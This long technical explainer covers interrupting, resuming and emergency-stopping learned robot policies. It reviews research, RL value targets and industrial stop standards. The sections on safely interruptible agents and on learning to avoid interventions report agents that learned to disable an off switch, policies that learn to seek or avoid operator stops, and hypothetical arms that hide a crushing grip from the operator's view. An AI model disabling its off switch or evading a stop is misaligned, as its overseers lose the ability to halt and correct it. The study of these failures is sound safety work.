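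Suppose a robot has knocked over a mug that it was about to hang on a hook. Pausing the arm makes the robot safe but leaves the mug lying on the table. Before resuming the policy, someone has to restore the task by standing the mug up and moving the gripper to where it can grasp the handle. If the operator resumes the policy straight after the pause, the robot may start pushing the mug off the table.

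The recovery routine in *CarryOn* (2026) suspends a VLA policy, tries to pick up the target object again, and measures the gripper's width after lifting to check that the object is there. If the routine fails, the software tries to move the arm back to an earlier pose and open the gripper, then requests that the policy resume, even if that fallback movement fails. This gives the robot another chance, but the policy may restart from a pose that nobody chose. A safer program would keep the robot paused and call a person.

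To restore the task, Hugging Face advises operators to steer the robot back to a familiar position from which it can still complete the current step, then demonstrate that step correctly. This advice follows *RaC* (2025), a method for training robots on long tasks. After the demonstration, RaC ends the attempt instead of returning control to the policy, because this produced better training data. Ending the attempt is practical in a laboratory, but a robot in use usually has to finish the job.

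Software can also rewind the robot to an earlier position. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that rewinding made it possible to recover from difficult failures and collect more useful corrections. But reversing the arm's path may not pick up a mug that has fallen on its side, and rewinding loses progress. When only the camera view had changed, all ten policies in *CALVIN-MAX* did 3 to 20 percentage points worse after a rewind than when they carried on.

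When recovery starts also matters. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a bowl that hit a drawer and fell. The automatic recovery began only after the arm had moved on, and the robot never retrieved the bowl.

### What researchers have measured after handback

The simplest case is a pause in which the robot stays where it is. In *PATCH*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that watches the part of the scene the robot's next actions will pass through. If an obstacle stays there, the robot stops and keeps its grasp. A second robot or a person clears the obstacle, and the policy resumes once the monitor has detected a clear path for long enough. In the tests, two robot arms folded towels and placed cups in a rack, using policies trained on demonstrations.

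| Monitor | Detected the problem | Resumed correctly | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Failure predictor based on earlier work | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| General vision-language model | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All three monitors usually detected the obstacle, but the other two were poor at detecting when it was gone. The vision-language model also took almost three seconds to respond. With each monitor, the number of finished tasks was only one below the number of correct resumptions, which suggests that deciding when to resume was the hard part. The test favoured resumption because nobody had moved the paused arm and the policies succeeded over 90% of the time without disturbances. Eighteen correct resumptions out of 20 are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%.

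After a human takeover, software can check whether the policy is ready to continue. In Tang and Zhi's system, the policy keeps proposing actions while the operator drives, but the robot does not carry them out. The software looks for similar moments in earlier successful recordings. It returns control if the camera views match and the proposed actions resemble the recorded ones in two checks in a row. It uses different thresholds for takeover and handback, so a small change in the score does not immediately send control back to the operator.

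Tang and Zhi tested their system on two real arms by moving a box 5 cm, so that the robot failed to grasp its lid. An operator then put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. In ten runs, the system always returned control after this correction and never before it. LazyDAgger, an older method, never returned control. RND-DAgger, also older, returned control in 75% of the cases where it should have, but only 12% of its handbacks were valid. When Tang and Zhi removed the comparison of actions from their system, both figures were 56%, because the scene could look familiar before the policy was ready to act correctly.

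This is good evidence about the timing of handback, but it comes from only one task and ten runs. At 30 checks a second, two consecutive checks take less than a tenth of a second, so control could also change while the operator is still moving. Having the software recommend handback and wait for the operator to confirm would prevent this unexpected change but add a short delay.

In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted what went wrong after interventions, although their supervisor was an AI model and the robot was simulated. GPT-6 Astra watched a VLA policy do household tasks and could reword the policy's instruction or, usually after two failed attempts at a step, take over the robot for a limited time. Before handing back control, it had to place the robot so that the target was visible and within reach, keep hold of any object and repeat the instruction for the current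 step. It then checked progress after a short run of new actions.

Supervision raised the number of completed scenes from 115 to 141 out of 200. Of the 65 scenes in which the supervisor took over, 20 succeeded, compared with 19 of the 31 in which it only reworded the instruction. The supervisor usually took over on harder problems, so this difference does not show that takeover was harmful.

In 35 scenes, the supervisor's first intervention came immediately after a recorded error. The robot later completed the affected step in 20 of them and failed in 13, and the outcome of the other two was unclear. In five of the failures, the policy could not find or select its target after handback. Safety rules blocked a retry or handback in six more, and the robot did not recover a dropped object in the other two. Some of the 35 interventions were reworded instructions, so these figures do not give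 a failure rate for handback alone.

In three scenes that the policy had completed without supervision, a takeover also left the robot unable to try again, because the supervisor's corrective grasp missed and its control program then kept the gripper closed. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the program, not to the rules for supervision. Checking the gripper before handback would have revealed the problem.

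### Checks before the robot moves again

These failures suggest several checks that software and operator can make together while the robot is paused.

| Check | Problem it can prevent |
|---|---|
| The operator has given a separate command to resume | Dropping the controller restarts the policy |
| The queue and any stored chunk used for blending are empty, and the camera images are new | The robot follows a plan for the old scene |
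| The policy's first command is close to the operator's last one | The arm jerks or the grip loosens |
| Gripper width or force matches what the hand should be holding | The robot carries an empty gripper or cannot open it |
| The next step is clear, and its target is visible and within reach | The robot skips a step or goes to the wrong object |
| The proposed actions resemble successful ones in similar scenes | The policy acts in a state it does not understand |

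The separate resume command serves the same purpose as the deliberate reset of an emergency stop. The other checks need limits suited to the task, because a 5° difference in a finger command may be harmless when the hand is empty but enough to make it drop a drill.

A policy can pass every check and still choose a bad action, so the robot should then move slowly at first to give an attentive operator time to pause it again. If any check fails, the robot should stay paused while a person decides whether to restore the task again or finish it by hand. It should keep its grip during this time unless the grip itself is dangerous.

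## Stopping and resetting a robot that is still learning

When an operator stops a robot that is still learning, the training program may store the stop as experience and change the policy because of it. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learned by RL to plug in industrial connectors while an operator watched and corrected it. The connectors snap into place and have a clearance of only 0.2 to 0.4 mm.

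A fixed program carries out the predictable steps, such as bringing the connector to the socket. The policy takes over for the fine insertion, where it controls the connector's movement in two horizontal directions and its rotation. It issues ten commands a second, based on wrist camera images and on position, speed and force readings.

While the operator holds down a button, commands from a six-axis joystick replace the policy's commands. The software restricts the joystick to the same three motions that the policy controls. During the insertion, the operator can use it to slide or turn the connector but not to lift it, because the fixed program controls the vertical motion. The operator needs a different control to stop the downward push.

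### Three hours of training

The operator first recorded 20 demonstrations. Stranghöner and colleagues then trained each method twice, for three hours each time, and tested the result in 20 attempts without help.

| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SHaRe-RL | 100% | 3.5 s |
| SHaRe-RL without interventions | 45% | 7.5 s |
| SHaRe-RL without interventions or demonstrations | 35% | 7.9 s |
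| Imitating demonstrations and corrections, with no RL | 80% | 7.4 s |
| RL with interventions but no fixed steps | 65% | 7.4 s |
| Skilled operator | 100% | 4.5 s |

The interventions more than doubled the success rate. They were long at the start of training, then became brief corrections, and stopped by the end. The policy also became faster than the operator. People using the joystick tended to align one direction at a time, whereas the policy learned to align several at once.

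With only two training runs and 20 test attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. The gap between 100% and 45% is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 45% and 35% could be.

### Limiting force before the operator can react

A wrong move can damage a connector before anyone presses a button. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, observed that their operator took an average of two seconds to react to a robot's mistake. In two seconds, the SHaRe-RL policy issues 20 commands. A separate software layer therefore lowers the maximum force as soon as the wrist sensor detects contact:

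F_limit = F_max × (m + (1 − m) × e^(−F/k))

F is the measured force, m is the smallest fraction of the maximum that the layer allows, and k sets how quickly the limit falls. The limit is 30 newtons in free space and settles at 5 newtons under contact. With invented values of m = 0.15 and k = 1.27 newtons, an arm that hits a rigid surface at the full 30 newtons would have successive limits of 4.5, 5.2, 4.9 and 5.0 newtons.

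The real robot responds more slowly. In 20 trials, the program commanded 20 newtons against a rigid stop, and the force took an average of 0.3 seconds to settle within 1 newton of the target. The layer therefore limits sustained pressing but not the first impact. Because the sensor is in the wrist, it would also miss a collision at the elbow. Within those bounds, the layer reacts much faster than a person, and it limits the operator's commands as well as the policy's.

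### Ending one attempt and starting the next

An attempt ends when a trained classifier detects that the connector is fully inserted, or after nine seconds. The classifier also supplies the reward, so if it mistook a half-inserted connector for a fully inserted one, it would end the attempt and reward a failed insertion.

A scripted motion then returns the arm to its starting area and adds a random offset, typically about 5 mm and 10°, so that the policy practises from different positions. This saves a lot of work, because three hours is enough time for 600 attempts even if every reset takes as long as the longest attempt.

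Stranghöner and colleagues do not explain how the robot withdraws an inserted connector, though the gripper presumably keeps hold of it and pulls. If the connector slips out, the arm might return to the start and begin another attempt with an empty gripper, but they do not describe this case. Someone who reaches in to replace the connector needs to pause the whole cycle, because the policy does not control the reset motion and the next attempt starts automatically.

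Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) used a looser reset in *BC-Z* while collecting demonstrations of 100 household tasks. They usually left the objects where the last task had put them and chose the next task at random. This varies the starting positions with little effort, but it would not work for a connector that has to come out of its socket before the robot can practise again.

Their operators also had a button that marked the attempt as a failure and moved the arm to its reset pose. Pressing it in alarm would therefore move the arm, perhaps towards the person who pressed it. A safer design would pause the robot and wait for a second command before moving it.

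### What happens when the operator lets go

With SHaRe-RL, releasing the button returns control to the policy. The system of Jang and colleagues works similarly, though its policy learned from demonstrations, not by RL. The operator holds a clutch on a virtual-reality controller to move the arm, and in autonomous mode the policy resumes when the operator releases the clutch. A button on the other controller switches the policy off, and the robot then stays still unless the operator moves it.

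The gripper has its own trigger, which opens the fingers when the operator lets go. If the operator drops the controller during a correction, the robot could therefore also drop its object.

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* presents WHIRL, an RL method for a robot hand with 16 joints. The paper leaves unclear whether the foot pedal is a toggle or has to be held down. The equipment description calls it a toggle, but the operator's instructions are to press it when the robot is about to fail and release it once the danger is over. An operator who accidentally releases the pedal stays in control if it is a toggle, but the policy resumes if it has to be held down.

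A joystick can also work without a separate switch. Holding it still hands control back to the policy, as in some of the shared-control systems described earlier.

| Control | Operator lets go during a correction |
|---|---|
| Held button or clutch | The policy resumes |
| Toggle pedal | The operator keeps control, and the robot receives no new motion from them |
| Joystick that serves as its own switch | The policy resumes |
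| Industrial enabling switch | The robot stops |

Buttons that the operator holds down suit training because they make short corrections easy, and Stranghöner and colleagues found that short, specific corrections helped the policy learn faster. But someone used to an industrial enabling switch may expect the robot to stop when they let go, so a learning robot also needs a separate pause control.

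### How the record of a stop changes the policy

Many RL algorithms estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward the robot can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before. If it continues indefinitely, the value is:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

After each step, the program adjusts its estimate towards a target:

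target = reward + 0.99 × (1 − d) × value of the next situation

Here d is 1 if the program has recorded that the task ended and 0 otherwise. WHIRL and *Res-HIL* use targets of this form, with a discount of 0.97. When an operator presses stop, the software has to set d to 0 or 1.

| Reward per step | Value of continuing | Target if the stop counts as the end | Target if it counts as an interruption |
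|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 1 | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 |
| −1 | −100 | −1 | −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100 |

In the first row, recording the stop as the end of the task lowers the target from 100 to 1. The algorithm then steers the policy away from whatever came before the stop, even if the operator only wanted to answer the phone. In the second row, the robot loses a point for every step, which is a common way to encourage speed. Recording the stop as the end of the task then makes being stopped look 99 points better than continuing, so the policy learns to seek the stop. If the program records the stop as an interruption instead, neither target changes.

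The direction of the effect can also vary within one task. WHIRL's reward settings give 10 points for success and −0.01 for every other step. A robot close to succeeding would lose several points if the program treated a stop as the end of the episode. A robot with no prospect of success has a long-run value of −0.01 / 0.03 ≈ −0.33, so a stop with a reward of −0.01 would be an improvement. The policy could therefore learn to avoid stops when the robot is close to succeeding and to seek them when it is stuck.

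Some stops end the task. If the operator stops the arm because it has crushed the connector, a low target is correct. The button press is the same when the operator stops the arm to take a phone call, so the operator should label the reason afterwards. The program also has to split the record at the reset. If it joins the last moment before the stop to the first moment after someone has moved the arm back, the policy learns that its last action moved the arm to the starting position.

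### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong (2016), mathematically defines an agent that does not learn from being interrupted. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it. If half the trips earn no reward, the average trip earns 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and neglect the more important job of carrying boxes in.

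Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. At each step, the probability of an action is:

θI × π_interrupt + (1 − θI) × π

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_interrupt is the imposed behaviour, such as standing still. I indicates whether the current situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and π_interrupt, θ can be raised towards 1 on some schedule that still lets the policy eventually do as well as the best uninterrupted policy could from the same situation. Such an agent learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

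One term in an algorithm's target can determine whether the algorithm meets this definition. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next situation, while SARSA (named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action) uses the value of the action that actually comes next.

Suppose inserting a connector is worth 10 points and standing still is worth 2, and the operator makes the arm stand still. With a discount of 0.99 and no immediate reward, Q-learning gives the previous step a target of 9.9, as if the arm had been free to continue. SARSA gives it 1.98, so the interruption makes approaching the socket look bad.

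Orseau and Armstrong prove that this can change what SARSA ends up learning. In their counterexample, the agent receives a reward of 0.9 per step if it stays where it is, or 1 per step if it moves to a place where the operator may interrupt it. With a discount of 0.5 and no interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. SARSA therefore learns to stay, and the operator never gets to interrupt it. Q-learning still learns to move. SARSA becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed.

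The RL algorithms in SHaRe-RL, WHIRL and Res-HIL resemble this corrected version, since their targets use the action that the current policy would choose next. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the result for Q-learning to any change to an agent's actions, and proved that the corrected SARSA also ignores such changes. In its experiments, a supervisor could block an agent's movement in a simulated grid unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Agents trained with plain SARSA or an algorithm that considered only the total reward learned to disable the switch, while those trained with Q-learning or the corrected SARSA did not.

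The same indifference was harmful in another grid, where drinking whisky earned a small reward but made the agent's later movements erratic. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. Similarly, a robot that ignores interference with its actions may fail to adapt to a worn motor.

Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can influence what the policy learns by choosing which action the program records. When an operator stops the robot, the program should record the action the robot carried out, such as standing still. If it records the action the policy selected, such as reaching forward, the policy learns that reaching forward does not work there. When a motor is worn, the program should record the selected action, because the policy needs to learn what its commands now do.

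### Assumptions that a real robot breaks

The proofs for Q-learning and SARSA describe what happens after unlimited practice in a simplified world.

| Assumption | On a real robot |
|---|---|
| There is a finite number of situations, with a stored value for each action | Joint angles vary continuously, and a neural network estimates the values |
| The agent can always get from any situation to any other | A broken connector stays broken |
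| The agent tries every action in every situation without end | Training takes hours, and the operator prevents dangerous actions |
| Interruptions do not always take effect during learning | A stop has to work every time |

The last assumption conflicts directly with safety. If an interruption always takes effect in some situation, the agent never discovers what its own choice would have led to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ approach 1 gradually, for example:

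θ = 1 − c / ln t

Here t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. At ten steps a second, three hours of training is 108,000 steps, and ln 108,000 is about 11.6. With c = 1, θ would be about 0.91. The program decides afresh at each step, so the policy would control about one step in twelve even while the operator held the button. With c = 0.01, it would control about one step in 1,160, which is still unacceptable for a safety stop.

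A robot designer should therefore make the stop reliable and give up the guarantee. This often has little effect on learning, because the policy does not need data on what would have happened if it had crushed the connector. The effect is larger if an overcautious operator always intervenes just before a difficult but harmless step, because the policy then gets no practice at that step.

### Learning from interventions on purpose

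A policy that ignores every interruption also ignores useful information about its mistakes. *Res-HIL* keeps a policy trained from demonstrations fixed and uses RL to learn corrections to it. Besides having the policy imitate the operator's corrections, the program penalises the three actions just before each intervention:

penalty = 0.05 × 0.6^i, for i = 0, 1 and 2

The penalties are 0.05 for the last action, 0.03 for the one before and 0.018 for the one before that. They apply to at most two interventions per attempt, so they total less than 0.2 points, compared with 10 points for success and −2 for failure. The policy therefore gains little by failing the task to avoid an intervention.

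On an easy peg-insertion task, this policy reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Removing imitation of the operator's corrections had a larger effect, leaving the policy at 20% success.

The penalty may fall on the wrong actions. The robot acts seven times a second, so the three penalized actions cover about 0.4 seconds. If an operator took two seconds to react, as in the system of Liu and colleagues, the penalty would miss the action that caused the problem and fall on three later ones. Liu and colleagues, who train by imitation, exclude from training the last 15 robot actions before an intervention, which matches their operator's delay.

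WHIRL predicts whether the operator will take over next, and uses this prediction to discourage actions that make a takeover likely. It leaves the prediction out of the targets for its value estimates because operators have different habits, and a cautious one would otherwise lower the estimated value of harmless situations. The prediction still directly affects which actions the policy chooses, so the policy is not indifferent to interruptions in Orseau and Armstrong's sense.

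The operator's rule was to take over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace or lose the object. At the end of training on the drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps with WHIRL and 11.3% with a version that had no predictive model. Without help, WHIRL opened the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts and the other version in 15. On a task that involved opening the drawer, placing an object inside and closing it, WHIRL succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and the other version in 12. Each method had only one training run per task, with the same operator throughout, so these two differences in success could be due to chance. The results for picking up and placing an object are stronger evidence, with 27 successes out of 30 for WHIRL and 18 for the other version.

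### Avoiding the cause or avoiding the stop

Suppose an operator stops a robot whenever it presses too hard on a connector. The policy could learn to press more gently, as the operator intended, but it could also learn to avoid the stop by never touching the connector.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrated this problem with a simulated spacecraft. A supervisor stopped the spacecraft if it descended too fast near the ground. Each stop gave a reward of −1, and all other steps gave 0. An algorithm that learned only from these rewards avoided the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

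The result depends on how much information about the task the stops provide. If the supervisor stops the robot whenever it departs from the best action, the robot can avoid every stop only by doing the task correctly. If the supervisor objects to just one dangerous action, many useless policies also avoid stops. Pronovost and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departing from an earlier policy that is already partly competent at the task. With this penalty, the spacecraft learned to land and coped better with delayed stops. The supervisor was always a program, so the experiments do not show how the method handles a distracted or inconsistent person.

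The earlier policy has to contain useful knowledge. When Pronovost and colleagues used one that had learned only to avoid interventions, further training hardly changed its success rate. For a real robot, demonstrations or a separate reward for finishing the task could supply the missing knowledge. WHIRL and Res-HIL use both.

A policy might also avoid the stop by affecting the operator. A robot arm could turn its wrist so that the operator cannot see the fingers crushing an object, or move so fast that the stop comes too late. The policy could learn this by trial and error, without any understanding of the operator, if those movements happened to bring fewer penalties. The agents that disabled the off switch in Langlois and Everitt's grid learned this way. WHIRL, Res-HIL and SHaRe-RL report no such behaviour, but their experiments were not designed to look for it.

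Designers can reduce this risk by penalising the cause directly, for example by using a force sensor to detect and penalise hard pressing whether or not the operator notices it. They can also compare how the policy behaves with the operator present and absent, and check for harm as well as task success. In its final tests, with the pedal disabled, WHIRL succeeded more often than the other methods, which is good evidence that it had learned more than how to avoid pedal presses. However, these tests counted only drops, timeouts and departures from the workspace as failures, so a trial in which the hand squeezed the object too hard could still count as a success.

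### When the policy stops learning

Once training ends and the policy is frozen, stopping the robot no longer changes the policy. Orseau and Armstrong note that a designer can simply add interruptions to the finished policy. Neither the choice between Q-learning and SARSA nor the recorded value of d has any further effect. However, a policy with a memory of recent images may still react to a pause during the same attempt.

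A frozen policy keeps what it learned during training. If it learned to rush past the point where the operator usually intervened, it will continue to rush.

A system may also be only partly frozen. Res-HIL and WHIRL both freeze a policy trained from demonstrations, but the RL corrections on top of it keep changing during training. In Liu and colleagues' system, the robot runs one fixed policy while the program trains the next on recordings that include the operator's interventions, so a stop can affect the next policy but not the current one.

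## The emergency stop of an industrial arm and the law behind it

An industrial arm's emergency stop must work independently of the policy. When the operator presses a red button, safety electronics bring the joints to rest whatever the policy is commanding. Three international standards describe how this should work. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop on machines in general. IEC 60204-1 covers a machine's electrical equipment from the point where the power supply connects (IEC, 2021, consolidated edition). ISO 10218 sets the requirements for industrial robots. Its 2025 version is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025).

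### One press of the button

An operator can stop an arm that a policy is moving by pressing the emergency stop button on the teach pendant, the robot's handheld control unit. The press forces open two separate contacts that normally let a signal through. *Amendment 1* (2021) to IEC 60204-1 requires direct opening action, meaning that the push itself separates the contacts without relying on a spring. If one contact or its wiring fails, the other still registers the press. After the press, the button stays down until someone releases it.

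The safety controller treats a missing signal as a command to stop, so a broken wire also stops the arm. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, the company's arms cut motor power immediately if they detect a severed wire in the emergency-stop circuit. In Ai and colleagues' correction system, by contrast, a disconnected touch sensor can return control to the policy.

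The safety controller works independently of the program that runs the policy. It usually commands every joint to brake under power, waits until the arm is still and then switches off the motors. Many motor drives perform this last step with a function called safe torque off, which blocks the energy a motor needs to produce torque. Safe torque off does not slow a moving joint or hold up a stationary one, so the arm also needs mechanical brakes.

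Universal Robots (2018) gives stopping times for an older series of arms. The normal emergency stop takes up to about 300 milliseconds on the smallest model and 400 on the two larger ones. The company also describes a worst case, in which the monitoring of every joint fails at once and the safety system cuts the power after 524 milliseconds, with the arm at full speed. The arm could then take 1,250 milliseconds to stop.

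A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 20 cm if it brakes steadily over 0.4 seconds. In the worst case, it would travel 52 cm before the power cut and, if it then slowed steadily, another 36 cm. Cutting power at once may not be the fastest way to stop an arm, because a motor without power cannot help to brake it.

### Stop categories and the protective stop

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power.

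| Category | How the arm slows down | Motor power | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mechanical brakes and friction | Off immediately | Faults and some emergency stops |
| 1 | The motors brake it | Off once the arm is still | Emergency stops |
| 2 | The motors brake it | Stays on | Protective stops |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. A category 2 stop resembles the *paused* state described earlier, except that a safety controller checks that the arm stays still.

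A light curtain (a row of light beams) or a laser scanner can trigger a protective stop without anyone pressing a button. It detects a person entering the danger area and signals the safety controller. Universal Robots calls its version a safeguard stop and makes it category 2. The installer can set the arm to resume automatically or wait for a manual reset.

Automatic resumption is reasonable for a fixed program, which continues from where it stopped. A learned policy needs the same checks before it resumes as after a takeover, because the person who broke the light beam may have moved the workpiece. If people regularly handle the parts, a manual reset is better.

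The 2025 standard also requires a safety function for a normal stop, for example at the end of a shift. This stop should not release the load by accident. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the ISO robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the normal stop is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. People who supervise a learned policy may interrupt it many times a day, so they particularly need a routine stop that keeps the object in the gripper.

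### The three-position enabling switch

Someone who works close to a moving arm, for example to program it, often holds an enabling switch. The arm can move only while the person keeps the switch in its middle position. Letting go stops the arm. The switch is designed so that squeezing harder also stops it, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. After a hard squeeze, the person has to let go completely before the switch permits motion again.

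The enabling switch permits motion, but a separate command starts it. By contrast, releasing many of the buttons and clutches used in robot training resumes the policy. A learning robot could have both kinds of control. The operator would hold an enabling switch in one hand to permit any motion at all, and a correction button in the other to select whether the operator or the policy commands the robot. If the operator dropped both, the robot would stop.

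ISO 10218 also provides for a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. If a person takes 0.4 seconds to react and the arm brakes steadily over another 0.4, the robot's hand travels 15 cm before stopping from that speed and 60 cm from 1 m/s. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that a programmer may be within the robot's reach and can activate the wrong function when the system is complex. A learned policy adds to this danger because the person holding the pendant does not know exactly where the arm will go next.

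### Resetting without restarting

Releasing the red button must not set the arm moving. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the text of ISO 13850, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may take effect before then. The reset must not start the machine either, so the operator has to clear the stop and then start the robot separately.

The gap between the two acts gives someone time to look at the machine. The standard's instructions call for inspecting it before the reset. An operator who pressed the stop on a portable control unit may be standing where they cannot see the whole machine, so IEC addresses an additional reset at a fixed point. Universal Robots' *Preventive Measures* similarly forbids software from automatically acknowledging and resetting stops that the company's arms trigger themselves, for example after a collision.

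A program that runs a learned policy can break this rule by accident. Programmers often make such software reconnect automatically after a dropped connection, because this saves time in the laboratory. If the program also sends the start command whenever it reconnects, the arm will move after the operator's reset without anyone requesting it. The robot's controller should therefore accept only a start command that a person gives after the reset, and ignore any already waiting.

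### How engineers state the reliability of a stop

Engineers rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the function from working when someone needs it, so a short circuit that makes the robot stop unnecessarily does not count. ISO 13849-1 divides the rates into Performance Levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL).

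| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| b | 3 to 10 in a million | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 in a million | 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 in a million | 3 |

The level depends on how the circuit is built and how well it detects its own faults, as well as on the calculated rate. In a Category 3 structure, for instance, no single fault may disable the safety function, which is one reason for duplicating contacts and processors. These structural categories are unrelated to stop categories 0, 1 and 2.

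Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* rates the company's safety functions at PL d, Category 3, with fewer than 0.18 dangerous failures per million hours each. At that rate, a given safety function on one robot running day and night would fail dangerously about once in 630 years. In a fleet of 10,000 such robots, it would fail about 16 times a year. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because a failure can lead to injury only if someone needs the stop before a technician finds the fault.

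The old ISO 10218 required PL d and Category 3 for all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, the new version sets a default for each function, and a designer can depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop and the enabling function, but only PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop. Umbreit's article calls the list of levels informative, but ISO's contents page (2025) marks the annex on safety-function performance as normative, meaning it is part of the requirements.

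The emergency stop probably has the lower default because it works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button in time, whereas a light curtain has to work every time someone walks in, even if nobody is watching. ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids designers to substitute it for guards and other safeguards.

### Why a gesture or a policy's own stop does not qualify

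The reliability of a stop depends on every part between the person and the brakes. Universal Robots tells installers to add the failure rate of any external device to that of the robot. If the robot's rate is 0.18 failures per million hours and the complete function has to meet PL d, which requires a total below 1, the device and its wiring must together stay below 0.82.

Consider the elbow flap that Zaman and colleagues tested, which failed on the first attempt in 10 of 211 trials. If an operator used it as an emergency stop once every 1,000 hours, the rate of missed stops would be:

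1/1,000 × 10/211 ≈ 0.000047 per hour

That is 47 per million hours, or 47 times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is rough because the standards' figure covers equipment faults, and a gesture recogniser can miss a gesture without any fault, though the operator is in equal danger either way.

More testing would not easily solve the problem. By the rule of three used earlier, showing a failure rate below one per million hours with 95% confidence takes three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one device. Manufacturers of relays and buttons avoid such long tests by calculating the rate from component data, the structure of the circuit and its ability to detect faults. A neural network has no comparable component data, and its errors depend on its inputs and tend to cluster.

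A policy that can output "stop" has further weaknesses. If it misidentifies a person's sleeve as a cloth it should pick up, the same error affects both its motion and its stop output, so it is unlikely to stop. The stop output also fails if the policy's program freezes, as would a stop key handled inside that program. After retraining, the policy may no longer stop in situations where it used to.

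Gestures and learned stops can still be useful additions to the wired button. The safety controller can accept a stop request from any of them as long as the button works without them. A false detection then wastes some time, and a missed one leaves the robot no less safe than it would be with the button alone. No learned component should be able to block or reset a stop.

The safety controller can also restrict the policy directly by checking speed and joint angles against fixed limits, which requires no understanding of the task. Universal Robots notes that tighter limits can shorten the stopping time.

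### How far away the light curtain has to be

A protective stop works only if the arm comes to rest before the person reaches it. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the sensor's detection zone and the danger:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them. ISO refers robot designers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, but a newer edition appeared in 2024, so a designer should check which constants apply.

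In the 2010 edition, K is 1,600 mm/s for a walking person, and C is 850 mm for a light curtain with beams so far apart that an arm can pass between them. Suppose the sensor and safety controller take 0.05 seconds and the robot takes 0.4 seconds to stop:

S = 1,600 × 0.45 + 850 = 1,570 mm

The light curtain must stand at least 1.57 m from the nearest point the moving arm can reach. With the worst-case stopping time of 1.25 seconds, this minimum rises to 2.93 m. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 16 cm, so a learned person detector that needed half a second to confirm a detection would add 80 cm.

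With a fixed program, an engineer can find the fastest part of the path and measure the stopping time there. OSHA notes that an industrial robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpieces and surroundings stay the same. A learned policy chooses its path from its sensor input, so the engineer has to assume the highest speed, heaviest load and longest reach that the safety controller allows. The formula also does not account for where the robot throws or drops things.

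In a workspace without a fixed boundary, both the person and the robot move, so the safe distance between them keeps changing. ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations, has a separate annex for calculating that distance.

### What remains after the arm has stopped

The safety circuit stops the motors, but the policy's program may keep running, receiving images and sending targets that the unpowered arm cannot follow. Suppose the latest target is 0.5 radians from a joint's actual angle when the operator resets the stop. With the stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian used earlier, the controller would apply 100 newton-metres as soon as power returned, unless a torque limit or another check prevented it. The stop signal should therefore also end the policy's session, and the first target after a restart should equal the measured position.

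An emergency stop may also cause the gripper to drop its load. On a Universal Robots arm, pressing the emergency stop cuts power to the tool connections, and the safety system does not monitor the gripper. A spring-closed gripper will keep its object, but one that needs power to squeeze may drop it. A vacuum gripper may hold its object for a while and then release it, perhaps after someone has walked up to inspect the arm.

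ISO 13850 leaves this problem to the designer. The emergency stop must not create additional hazards, and the standard notes that equipment such as magnetic clamps may have to keep working. It also requires a design that lets a person decide to press the button without having to think about the consequences. If an operator hesitates because the robot is holding a pan of hot oil, the emergency stop is badly designed. A gripper that has independent power, or that holds without power, would remove that reason to hesitate, but it could also keep somebody's fingers trapped. The standard therefore requires that the stop not interfere with functions that release trapped people.

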